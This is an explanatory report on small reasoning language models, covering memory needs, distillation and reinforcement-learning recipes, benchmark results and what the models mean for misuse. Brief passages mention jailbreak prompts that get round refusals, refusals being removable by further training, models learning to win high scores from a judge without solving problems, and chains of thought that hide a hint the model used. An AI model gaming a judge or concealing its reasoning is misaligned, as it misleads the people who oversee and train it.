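# Small reasoning language models: what they can do and what they mean for misuse

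## What a small reasoning model is

A small reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, and small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, a laptop or a phone. Such models became common in 2025. The best now solve competition mathematics problems about as well as systems at least a hundred times their size, though they recall far fewer facts. Many are free to download, so people can run them at home without a company monitoring the exchange. This makes them useful to anyone with private data or a small budget, and it is also why people who study AI misuse have started to test them.

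### Parameters, tokens and experts

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. It processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. To write, it produces one token, adds it to the text, and predicts again. It calculates each prediction using numbers set during training, called parameters or weights. People usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, and "3B" in a model's name means it has three billion.

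In a dense model, every parameter helps compute every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits most of its parameters into blocks called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters in total, and the router in each layer picks 4 of 32 experts, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Each token uses only 3.6 billion parameters, called the active parameters.

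The active count understates the model's size, and speed figures divided by it can exaggerate the model's advantage. *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025), a study of the resources needed to run the model, reports 8.66 tokens per second for each billion active parameters, against 0.74 for the dense model Qwen3-32B. Most of this twelvefold difference arises because GPT-OSS-20B's speed is divided by a smaller number of active parameters. Multiplying each figure by the model's active parameters gives total speeds of roughly 31 and 24 tokens per second, a gain of about a third.

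Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, mostly run on their developers' own servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Safeguards against misuse include trained refusals, output filters, monitoring and account bans. Only the refusals are built into the weights, and further training can remove them. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot add protections or revoke access after releasing a model's weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its large open-weight reasoning model, reports how often the model gave unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts, which are instructions written to get round refusals. The rate was 4.3% with the company's filtering system and 85.9% for the model alone, which is all that people who download the weights receive.

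### Why size decides where a model runs

To run at a useful speed, a model's parameters must be in memory. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Developers usually store parameters at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, which gives the rule of thumb in Hugging Face's *Optimizing LLMs for Speed and Memory* that X billion parameters need about 2X gigabytes. A 3-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 6 GB. Quantization rounds the parameters so that each needs fewer bits. At 4 bits each, the same model takes about 1.5 GB.

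| Total parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Where the 4-bit version fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 0.5 GB | phone |
| 3 billion | 6 GB | 1.5 GB | phone |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | laptop |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | graphics card with 24 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | two such cards |
| 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB | data-centre server |

The last row gives the size of DeepSeek-R1. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *A short survey on small reasoning models* that serving it efficiently takes at least eight data-centre graphics cards with 80 GB of memory each.

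Rounding reduces accuracy by varying amounts. In a Hugging Face test, a coding model with 15.5 billion parameters used 29 GB of memory at 16 bits, 15 GB at 8 bits and 9.5 GB at 4 bits, with almost the same output each time. But the test used a single easy prompt, and Hugging Face warns in its guide that 4-bit storage can often change results.

A model also needs memory beyond its weights. While it writes, it keeps intermediate results for every token so far, so this working memory grows with the length of the text. For Qwen3 8B at 32,768 tokens, the online tool *LLM Memory Calculator* gives 4.5 GiB of working memory on top of 14.9 GiB of weights at 16 bits (a GiB is slightly more than a GB). For a 3-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) estimates a peak of 2.6 to 2.9 GB, nearly double the size of the weights, with inputs of at most 2,500 tokens. Reasoning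 models write much more than this. gpt-oss-20b averages over 20,000 tokens per problem on the AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics competition.

The memory a mixture-of-experts model needs depends on its total parameter count, because the router may select any expert for the next token, so all of them must stay in memory. The gpt-oss-20b file is 12.8 GiB, with most parameters stored at 4.25 bits, and OpenAI says the model needs at least 16 GB of memory. An estimate based only on its active parameters would be about 2 GB.

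### How a model learns to reason

Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* recounts how researchers found that adding "let's think step by step" to a question improved the answer. A reasoning model works through steps without being asked, because its training rewarded it for doing so or gave it examples to copy. The written steps, called a chain of thought, let the model build on earlier results and correct mistakes. They do not reliably show how the model reached its answer. For example, Anthropic found that models given a hint in the prompt may use it without mentioning it in the steps.

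Supervised fine-tuning trains a model that has already learned from a large body of text to imitate worked answers to questions. For each token of an answer, training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability it gives that token, given the question and everything before it. Wang and colleagues write the quantity to be minimised as the negative sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so tokens the model gave a very low probability add a lot to the total, while those it expected add almost nothing. The result depends on the examples, and worked solutions by people tend to leave out the false starts and checking, which may be exactly what a model needs to copy.

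Distillation avoids this by having a stronger model, the teacher, write the examples. The smaller model, the student, learns from them by supervised fine-tuning. This form of distillation needs only the teacher's text, not its parameters. DeepSeek trained R1's students on about 800,000 samples, of which *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) counts about 600,000 as reasoning. Other groups have managed with far fewer. The Bespoke-Stratos models learned from 17,000 chains of thought, which their makers had filtered for correct answers.

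Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, without needing worked examples. In the version that *DeepSeek-R1* describes, the model makes 16 attempts at a question, and a program compares each final number with the known answer or runs the code against test cases. The method then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question, so a model must already succeed sometimes for this training to help. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge reasoning problems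 because, in long training runs, the model can learn to get high scores from the judge without solving the problem.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, and it can change the model's score without changing its weights. One way to use more of it is to reason for longer. gpt-oss-20b has low, medium and high reasoning settings, and moving from low to high raises its score on the 2025 AIME from 37% to 92%. Another way is to make many attempts. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. On the 2024 AIME, R1's pass@1 was 79.8% and its pass@64 was 90.0%. Someone still has to pick out the correct attempt, which is easy if a program can test each one. If no program can, choosing the most common answer works fairly well, and R1 scored 86.7% that way. Small models take little compute to run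 many times, so their scores mean little unless the number of attempts and the amount of reasoning are also reported.

### Where "small" stops

Researchers do not agree on how large a small model can be, as *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) points out. Some set the limit at one billion parameters, according to *Towards a Small Language Model Lifecycle Framework* (2025). *Less Is More* (2026), on building models into a phone app, sets it at three billion. Wang and colleagues set it at about ten billion for small reasoning models specifically, and *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, sets it at about twenty billion.

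*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough for one user. It offers ten billion parameters only as a rough guide for 2025. A definition based on hardware suits this report because misuse depends on who can run which models. Here, "small" means a model that runs on a single consumer graphics card, in practice up to about 30 billion parameters in total. This includes gpt-oss-20b but excludes a 70-billion-parameter model. The category is wide, and what holds at 30 billion parameters may well fail at 1 billion, so this report always gives model sizes.

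### From o1 to models of one billion parameters

Small models for mathematics and code existed before 2024, but most were specialists. The change began with a frontier model, OpenAI's o1, announced on 12 September 2024 and trained by reinforcement learning to use a chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported 74% on that year's AIME, against 9% for its earlier model GPT-4o, and showed that accuracy rose with both more training and more time spent on each answer. OpenAI kept the weights private and hid the raw chain of thought, citing competitive advantage among its reasons. Others could use o1 but not easily distill its reasoning into their own models, because they would need the raw chain of thought as training data.

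In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that shows its reasoning, and described the method. Few people could run a model with 671 billion parameters, so DeepSeek also fine-tuned six existing open-weight models (1.5 to 70 billion parameters) on samples generated by R1, without reinforcement learning. The smallest scored 29% on the 2024 AIME, three times GPT-4o's result. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 34%, while GPT-4o scored 50%.

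Before turning to distillation, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning alone on two small models, a 7-billion-parameter dense model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts. Neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and both fell into repetition as their answers grew longer. But *DeepSeek-R1* reports a run on a different 7-billion-parameter model, already specialised in mathematics, which scored 22%, compared with 8% for the ordinary version of that model. The choice of starting model therefore matters as well as size.

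Since then, developers have built models of roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters mainly for reasoning. The Chinese company Weibo released VibeThinker-3B in June 2026, and Paradigma released Limite 1B, trained from scratch on mathematics, in November. Both score about 94% on the 2026 AIME. Scores this high could reflect contamination, which is the presence of test questions or near copies of them in the training data. Both teams report filtering for it.

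### Which abilities shrink

*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) offers an explanation for this pattern, which it calls the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. It suggests that a few billion parameters can hold the procedures needed to reason towards a checkable answer, whereas broad knowledge needs a large model because each obscure fact takes up its own space. The procedures are compact and reusable, and consist of searching, keeping to constraints, noticing errors and combining steps. The paper's own model fits the hypothesis, since it equals the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2 on the AIME but trails it by 12 points on GPQA Diamond. gpt-oss-20b fits it too, with weaker results on knowledge questions that OpenAI attributes to its size. Limite is the extreme case, and *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo et al., 2026) warns that outside mathematics the model may replace a request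 with a mathematical problem that resembles it.

This evidence is hard to interpret because mathematics and programming, which are compact in the sense Xu and colleagues mean, are also the subjects where a program can check the answer, so the training methods work best there. *Does Reasoning Require Scale?*, a researcher's essay, makes a similar point and leaves open whether other kinds of reasoning will also fit in small models. If small models lag in other subjects because they lack capacity, the gap should last, but it could close quickly if the cause is that nobody has found a good training signal. Capacity may also matter less once a model has a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory, instructions and checks, since a model that can search the web need not store every fact.

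The distinction matters in practice for misuse. Breaking into a computer is like a programming contest in that a program can check whether an attempt worked. Making a biological weapon seems to depend more on scattered facts and on laboratory skill that no program can score. If the hypothesis is right, the first ability should carry over well to small models and the second poorly. This is a guess from analogy and needs testing. A fair test needs serious elicitation, meaning that the evaluator works hard to bring out the most a model can do. It should also measure uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's chance of completing a task compared with what they could use without it.

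## Training experiments that teach small models to reason

A few billion parameters may be enough to hold the procedures of mathematical reasoning, but the model still has to learn them. Developers can train it on ordinary text at the start, on worked solutions from stronger models, and with rewards for correct answers. Experiments so far suggest that rewards mostly refine what the model has already learned from the text and solutions, so much of the ability of good small models comes from larger ones. Someone with only a modest budget and a set of checkable problems therefore probably couldn't build a strong small reasoner through rewards alone.

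### VibeThinker-3B, step by step

Weibo's team began with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It is a base model, which means it has been trained to predict a large body of text but not yet trained as an assistant or a reasoner. Xu and colleagues describe only post-training, the training that follows this first stage.

The team first collected mathematics problems with trustworthy answers and programming problems with tests. They rewrote these into new problems, had stronger, unnamed teacher models attempt each one several times, and treated the most common answer as correct. They then used the teachers' solutions for supervised fine-tuning, keeping several different solutions to the same problem so that the model would have more approaches to try during reinforcement learning. Filters removed repetitive text, badly posed problems, overlaps with test questions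 and solutions that failed the checks.

The first stage of fine-tuning made five passes through the whole collection, and the second made two passes through a harder subset. This subset left out solutions shorter than 5,000 tokens and kept only problems that the older VibeThinker-1.5B had got wrong in at least six of eight attempts.

During both stages the team saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and tested them separately in each domain. For each domain it picked the checkpoint with the best pass@k, rather than pass@1, which most developers would use, and then merged these specialists into one model. For the 1.5B model, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Tiny Model, Big Logic* that they chose specialists for algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, and set each parameter of the merged model to the plain average of the four specialists' values. The merged model did well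 on both pass@1 and pass@k, so the variety did not reduce accuracy.

Next, the team used reinforcement learning on mathematics, then code, then science. Before each phase, it removed problems that the current model always or never solved. The team had started the 1.5B model with a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer and raised the limit later, which saved computation. The same approach harmed the 3B model. Because long solutions were cut off early in training, the model learned to end its answers too soon and never fully recovered, so the team allowed 64,000 tokens from the start.

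A further round of mathematics training favoured shorter solutions. For example, if two attempts are correct, one with 10,000 tokens and the other with 20,000, their rewards change from 1 each to 1.2 and 0.8. Wrong attempts still earn 0. The average reward stays the same, but the model learns to prefer shorter correct answers.

Training on one subject after another can erode what the model learned earlier. The team therefore gathered correct solutions from the checkpoints saved after the mathematics, code and science stages, and fine-tuned a single model on them. This is self-distillation, since the teachers are earlier versions of the same model. The team favoured solutions to which the model being trained still gave a fairly low probability, because it would learn little from text it would have written anyway. A final round of reinforcement learning trained the model to follow instructions.

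The recipe is detailed, but Sebastian Raschka's *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* points out that Weibo did not publish a controlled test of every stage, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the merging, the self-distillation or the reinforcement learning.

### The weighting rule

Under the standard method, a model already learns nothing from a problem that it always or never solves. VibeThinker's method takes this further and gives most weight to problems that the model solves about half the time. It multiplies the score of every attempt at a problem by

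w = exp(−γD)

where γ sets how steeply the weight falls. Xu and colleagues define D in the 1.5B paper, where they write the coefficient as λ:

D = p ln(p / ½) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / ½)

p is the share of attempts that were correct. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when p is one half and grows as p approaches 0 or 1. The 3B paper does not give the value of γ, so the last two columns below use invented values to show its effect.

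| Success rate p | D | w | w if γ = 1 | w if γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7/8 | 0.316 | exp(−0.316γ) | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.693 | exp(−0.693γ) | 0.50 | 0.03 |

The rule makes no practical difference in the bottom row, because every attempt in such a group already scores zero. It matters in cases like 7/8, where the standard method gives each of the seven correct attempts a score of about +0.38 and the one failure about −2.65. These scores average 0.66 in absolute value, compared with 1 for an even split, and setting γ to 1 reduces that average to 0.48.

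The rule is also symmetric, so a problem the model solves once in eight attempts gets the same reduced weight as one it solves seven times. That seems questionable, because a problem the model has only just begun to solve may deserve more weight than one it has nearly mastered.

### Limite 1B and its training compute

Prignano and colleagues at Paradigma trained Limite from random parameters, only for mathematics. The model has 1.04 billion parameters in 48 layers, the successive steps through which it processes each token. VibeThinker-3B has about three times as many parameters but only 36 layers. The team chose a deep, narrow design because they hypothesized that hard problems need more operations in sequence. To save memory on long solutions, three of every four layers use only the last 1,024 tokens, and the fourth uses the whole text. The extra layers slow down each token because the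 model must run them in order.

The team trained the base model on 237 billion tokens, using 48 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It puts the total training compute at about 1.71 × 10²¹ operations, which it estimated with a common rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of six counts roughly two operations per parameter to predict each token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The first phase of training therefore took 6 × 1.04 billion × 237 billion, or 1.48 × 10²¹, operations, leaving 0.23 × 10²¹ to explain. Distillation on 26 billion tokens of solutions accounts for 0.16 × 10²¹. The remaining 0.07 × 10²¹ corresponds to about 11 billion tokens, at least some of which must come from the later fine-tuning.

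The total leaves out reinforcement learning, which seems to add few operations. The first two of Limite's three runs would have added about 5% to the total if every attempt had reached its length limit. Reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of the training time, because the model has to generate its attempts one token at a time.

Limite's parameters were trained from scratch, but other models wrote at least a third of the text it first learned from, even without counting the synthetic part of its question-and-answer data. Synthetic textbooks, lecture notes and dialogues make up 19% of the training mixture. Filtered web pages make up another 35%, and about 40% of those are synthetic rewrites. Many of these documents contain explicit reasoning, so Limite's base model had seen a great deal of step-by-step work before its post-training began.

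### MobileLLM-R1 and the choice of text

Meta's MobileLLM-R1 models have between 140 million and 950 million parameters. In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) investigated which training text prepares such small models to reason. They trained models on a collection of datasets, leaving out a different one each time, and measured how well each model predicted sample texts on code, mathematics and general knowledge. Removing FineWeb-Edu, a large set of educational web pages, worsened predictions the most in all three areas. Code data also helped with mathematics more than mathematics data helped with code.

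They then estimated how much each source improved predictions on the sample texts and drew more heavily on the useful sources. In a later phase, they discarded individual examples that no longer helped. After two rounds, most of the remaining examples had no positive effect, which the team took as a sign that the model had learned what it could from them.

The largest MobileLLM-R1 model learned from 4.2 trillion tokens, about 12% of the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3, and matched or beat Qwen3-0.6B on several reasoning tests. That is little training for a general model, but by the same rule of thumb it took about 2.4 × 10²² operations, 14 times Limite's total. The finished MobileLLM-R1 scored 15.5% on the 2024 AIME, and Limite's base model matched that before any post-training when its prompt opened a reasoning section. Concentrating on one subject evidently saves a lot of compute.

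The paper's main comparison is with OLMo 2, a fully open model with 1.48 billion parameters, which scored 0.6% on the AIME. Most of that gap probably comes from post-training. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned both models on the same worked solutions, MobileLLM-R1 scored 57.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and OLMo 2 scored 53.0%. MobileLLM-R1 is a third smaller, so its better initial training text still helped. But its developers also claim five times OLMo 2's accuracy on MATH, and that advantage nearly disappears when both models are trained on the same solutions.

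Size still counts below a billion parameters. With the same fine-tuning data, the 360-million-parameter version scored 19.2% on MATH and the 140-million-parameter version 4.8%.

### Thirteen trained parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, let reinforcement learning change almost nothing. They froze all 7.6 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of Qwen2.5 that already follows instructions, and trained 13 extra numbers. A fixed formula spreads these numbers across the model:

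W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

W is one of the model's tables of parameters. The method calculates U, Σ and V once to describe the main directions in that table, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on change during training. Different layers can share these numbers, so the total can fall to 13 or even one.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91% with 13 trained numbers, which take up 26 bytes, and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues explain the difference by how much information the model has to absorb under each method. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy every token of a worked solution, including wording that doesn't affect the answer. In reinforcement learning, the reward carries at most one bit per attempt, which indicates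 whether the answer was right.

Twenty-six bytes seem too few to contain a method for solving word problems, so the model probably already had one. The team suggests that training mainly changed the model's style, for instance by making its answers longer.

The first result may exaggerate the effect. In a second set of comparisons, the same model starts at 88% on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers raises its score to 92%. The starting scores presumably differ because of prompting or grading, so part of the original 15-point gain could come from learning to present answers in the expected form. Better evidence comes from a wider set of six mathematics benchmarks, where training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training every parameter.

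This method also works less well on smaller models. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training 16 parameters recovered only about 29% of the full gain. Meta's Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models of similar performance, perhaps because Qwen's earlier training included similar problems. All the tests were in mathematics.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Small changes to the parameters could still have large effects on what a model writes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined these effects on the output. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning alone, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's top choice for the next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions changed about 4%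 of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%).

Some of those choices look trivial. The trained model nearly always opens with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word recovered 35% of the gain. But the training taught more than mannerisms, and the trained model seems to have learned when to change course, which a simple rule cannot imitate. It often writes "Wait" before checking a step, but when the researchers inserted reflective words by fixed rules, accuracy fell below 5%. In a sample of successful answers from the combined models, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Replacing 4% of tokens can still redirect everything after them, and the combined answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

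The base model also caught up when it had 256 attempts at each problem, with a pass@256 of 61.6% against 61.4% for the trained model. Many researchers read results like this as a sign that reinforcement learning helps a model more reliably find solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ones.

That reading needs some care because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 256 times would hit the right one about 23% of the time. The base model also gives more varied answers, with an average of 9.4 different answers in 16 attempts compared with 8.0 for the trained model, so it has more chances to be right by luck. The combined models reached 67.5%, above the trained model alone, which shows that the trained model's choices can be useful in ways its own pass@256 does not capture. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not prove the trained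 model found reasoning paths unavailable to the base model.

Limite's records include tests of the model after each stage, all with the same generous limit of about 127,000 tokens per answer. HMMT is a mathematics tournament that students at Harvard and MIT organise.

| After this stage | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | Average tokens on AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 81.8% | 66.5% | 24,219 |
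| Preference training | 91.3% | 74.2% | 32,800 |
| First reinforcement learning run | 88.5% | 72.2% | 19,502 |
| Second run | 87.0% | 72.2% | 18,376 |
| Fine-tuning and merging | 91.4% | 80.8% | 21,121 |
| Third run | 94.0% | 83.6% | 29,863 |

The preference training showed the model pairs of answers, one from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, and taught it to favour the larger model's. Under a generous token limit, the first reinforcement learning run then slightly reduced accuracy and made answers 40% shorter. Under a tighter limit of 61,440 tokens, the same run raised the HMMT score from 62.4% to 73.0%. Much of that gain must come from more answers finishing within the limit. The third run raised accuracy under the generous limit, but it also made answers 41% longer. The team attributes the improvement in accuracy to a stronger starting point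 and a second model that it had trained to judge how promising each partial solution was.

Progress had stalled between the second and third runs. Prignano and colleagues believed that reinforcement learning in their setting tended only to strengthen what the model could already do, so they fine-tuned the model on new solutions to the kinds of problems it still failed. The HMMT score rose by 8.6 points. We would expect this gain if worked examples add abilities that reinforcement learning alone does not, though merging checkpoints may also have helped.

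*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues, by contrast, that reinforcement learning can build reasoning paths that the base model lacked, by improving small steps and combining them. Some arithmetic shows how this could work. If a solution needs ten independent steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the solution in about 3% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in about 60%. The model could already do each step before the improvement, but it rarely completed all ten, and it would almost never have completed thirty.

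So the disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. The sharpening account fits the experiments on Qwen and Limite well, and a base model's weaknesses limit what rewards can achieve. But reinforcement learning may still add substantial practical value, because an ability that appears once in 256 attempts is of little use when nobody can check the answers. Making that ability reliable may matter more than whether the base model already had it.

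### Distillation or direct reinforcement learning

Direct reinforcement learning needs no teacher model, which makes it attractive to a small group working alone, but it has produced modest results on hard problems at small scale. Zhang and colleagues trained models this way that scored 23% on the 2024 AIME with 4 billion parameters and 27% with 8 billion. DeepSeek's specialised 7-billion-parameter model did no better, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model with R1 as its teacher scored 29%.

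These comparisons are rough. Zhang and colleagues capped answers at 8,192 tokens, which handicaps a model that would do better with longer answers. A better starting model also helps. Morris and colleagues list a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model whose score rose from 13% to 40% after full reinforcement learning. But that model is almost five times the size of DeepSeek's student, and copying a good teacher still seems to have an advantage for very small models.

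Most of Limite's improvement came at the distillation stage. Its base model scored 17% on the 2026 AIME with a reasoning prompt and a limit of 8,192 tokens. After distillation it scored 82% with a longer limit, and the later stages added 12 points in total. The longer limit explains some of the first jump, but probably not most of it, because the base model had never learned to write solutions that long.

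Distillation needs a suitable student, as MobileLLM-R1's 15.5% shows. The best small models use both distillation and reinforcement learning. VibeThinker-1.5B went from 6.7% to 80.3% on the 2024 AIME through fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, although its makers do not report how much each contributed. It makes sense to train the student first on a teacher's solutions that it would rarely find itself, and then use rewards to make it produce them reliably.

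### Teachers and costs

The reported costs are low partly because each project inherits work that somebody else paid for.

| Model | Starting point | Help from other models | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Solutions for distillation, mostly from public datasets | $7,800 for post-training |
| VibeThinker-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Several solutions per problem from unnamed stronger models | Undisclosed |
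| Limite 1B | Random parameters | 5.5 million solutions from VibeThinker-3B, plus text and solutions from other models | 1.71 × 10²¹ operations, without reinforcement learning |
| MobileLLM-R1 950M | Random parameters | Public collections of worked solutions | About 2.4 × 10²² operations by the rule of thumb |
| Zhang and colleagues' 4B model | Qwen3-4B-Base | None after the base model | Undisclosed |

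The $7,800 covers 3,900 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at $2 an hour. Xu and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1's post-training at $294,000, nearly 40 times as much. But the $7,800 excludes Alibaba's training of the base model, which is a large contribution. Even Qwen3-0.6B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, took about 1.3 × 10²³ operations by the rule of thumb, some 76 times Limite's total.

Limite's figure is more complete, but it is still far below the compute thresholds that regulators use. If the 48 chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the first phase of training would take about a day and cost roughly $2,000 at the same hourly price. Actual spending was surely higher, since the team also paid for trial runs, reinforcement learning and generating data. Even so, a small company or a university group could afford the final training run.

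That low price depends on the teacher. For each token of VibeThinker-3B's solutions, Limite learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely candidates, which contain much more information than the chosen token alone. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can calculate these probabilities. With a third of the parameters, Limite scored close to the teacher on the AIME and higher on HMMT.

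Limite's main teacher was another small model, with public weights, that had itself learned from stronger models. Once a good student model is public, other groups can use it to train their own models without access to the original teacher. This weakens the protection that OpenAI gained by hiding o1's chain of thought.

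## Benchmark comparisons with larger models

VibeThinker-3B scores about as well as DeepSeek V3.2, a model more than 200 times its size, on competition mathematics and on a standard programming test. It falls behind on graduate-level science, harder programming problems and questions drawn from research papers. It still performs well on new programming problems, so memorised answers probably don't explain most of its results. But the AIME, a mathematics competition, is now too easy to separate the best models, and developers have published little about how models this small perform on long tasks.

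### What the tests contain

The AIME has 30 problems a year, split between two papers. They use only school mathematics, but each takes several steps.

LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contest websites. The model writes a program from a description of the task, and the grader runs it against test cases. Each problem is dated, so testers can choose ones published after a model was trained. The scores below come from version 6.

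GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Specialists wrote them to be hard for people outside the field, even with a search engine. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Most questions need both specialist facts and some reasoning, so it is difficult to tell which of the two a model lacks.

### VibeThinker-3B against two larger models

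Xu and colleagues compare their model with many others, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, whose size Google has not disclosed.

| Test | What it covers | VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671B) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | School competition mathematics | 94.3% | 94.2% | 91.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | Harder competition mathematics | 89.3% | 90.2% | 97.5% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 olympiad-level problems | 76.4% | 78.3% | 83.1% |
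| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming contests | 80.2% | 80.8% | 87.4% |
| OJBench | Harder programming contests | 38.6% | 48.4% | 58.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 70.2% | 82.4% | 91.9% |
| IFBench | Obeying precise instructions | 74.5% | 60.7% | 70.4% |

VibeThinker's scores are averages over 64 attempts at each AIME problem, 16 at each GPQA question and 8 at each programming problem. The other models' scores come from published reports and leaderboards, so Sebastian Raschka warns that the models did not all run in the same evaluation harness.

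VibeThinker's 0.1-point lead over DeepSeek V3.2 on the AIME amounts to about two more correct answers in 1,920 attempts, so the two models are level on that test. The AIME also no longer separates strong models well. Gemini 3 Pro scores lower than VibeThinker on it, but leads by 8 points on HMMT and by 20 on OJBench.

Both larger models date from late 2025, about half a year before VibeThinker-3B. A fairer comparison is with GLM 5.2, a 753-billion-parameter model released in the same month as VibeThinker-3B. GLM 5.2 scores 99.2% on AIME 2026, so it fails on fewer than one attempt in 100, while VibeThinker-3B fails on about six in 100.

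The 12-point gap on GPQA Diamond is larger than it looks because some correct answers are guesses. If a model can solve some questions and picks answers at random on the rest, a score of 70.2% means it can solve about 60% of the questions, and 82.4% means it can solve about 77%.

### Limite and other recent small models

Prignano and colleagues tested Limite and other small models with the same graders and 32 attempts per problem. They measured VibeThinker-3B at 93.85% on AIME 2026, close to the 94.3% its developers report, which is useful confirmation from another company. The table also includes published scores for GLM 5.2. The Apex Shortlist is a set of very hard competition problems, and ArXivMath consists of questions based on recent research papers.

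| Model | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | Apex Shortlist | ArXivMath May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limite 1B | 94.0% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 25.1% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 90.2% | 67.8% | 26.9% | 21.8% |
| VibeThinker-3B | 93.9% | 79.0% | 46.4% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.4% | 70.4% | 30.7% | 31.6% |
| MUSE-Glimmer-30B | 93.4% | 80.9% | 51.7% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.2% | 77.1% | 40.2% | 35.8% |
| GLM 5.2 (753B) | 99.2% | 92.5% | 68.1% | 56.7% |

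Limite scores 94.01% on AIME 2026. With a thirtieth of the parameters, it is about level with MUSE-Glimmer-30B on the first three tests and ahead of Gemma-4-31B. On ArXivMath, Limite falls behind Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, and GLM 5.2 more than doubles its score. Part of GLM 5.2's lead could come from grading, because Prignano and colleagues found mistakes in the standard ArXivMath grader and used a different one for the models they tested. But the 32-point gap seems too wide for grading alone to explain.

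Training after distillation also helped Limite much less on the research questions in ArXivMath than on the Apex Shortlist. Its Apex Shortlist score doubled from 25.3% to 50.8%, but its ArXivMath score rose only from 20.5% to 25.1%. Prignano and colleagues say the model may struggle with knowledge of the literature. The research questions may also be harder in other ways, so the smaller gain doesn't show that missing knowledge is the cause.

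Limite's failures are more obvious outside mathematics. When a user asked for a simple explanation of photosynthesis, it began to describe a cell dividing into two cells, each of which can divide again. It had apparently turned the question into a counting problem. The team chose this example as an illustration and did not measure how often such failures happen. Limite has had little training in following instructions, so its small size may not be the main cause.

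MiniCPM5-2B, which the Chinese group OpenBMB released in September 2026, is more of a general assistant. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5 2B* reports scores of 86.5% on AIME 2026 and 69.1% on LiveCodeBench v6. The model's programming ability drops quickly as problems get harder. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a separate programming test, it solves 68.0% of the easy problems and 17.5% of the medium ones.

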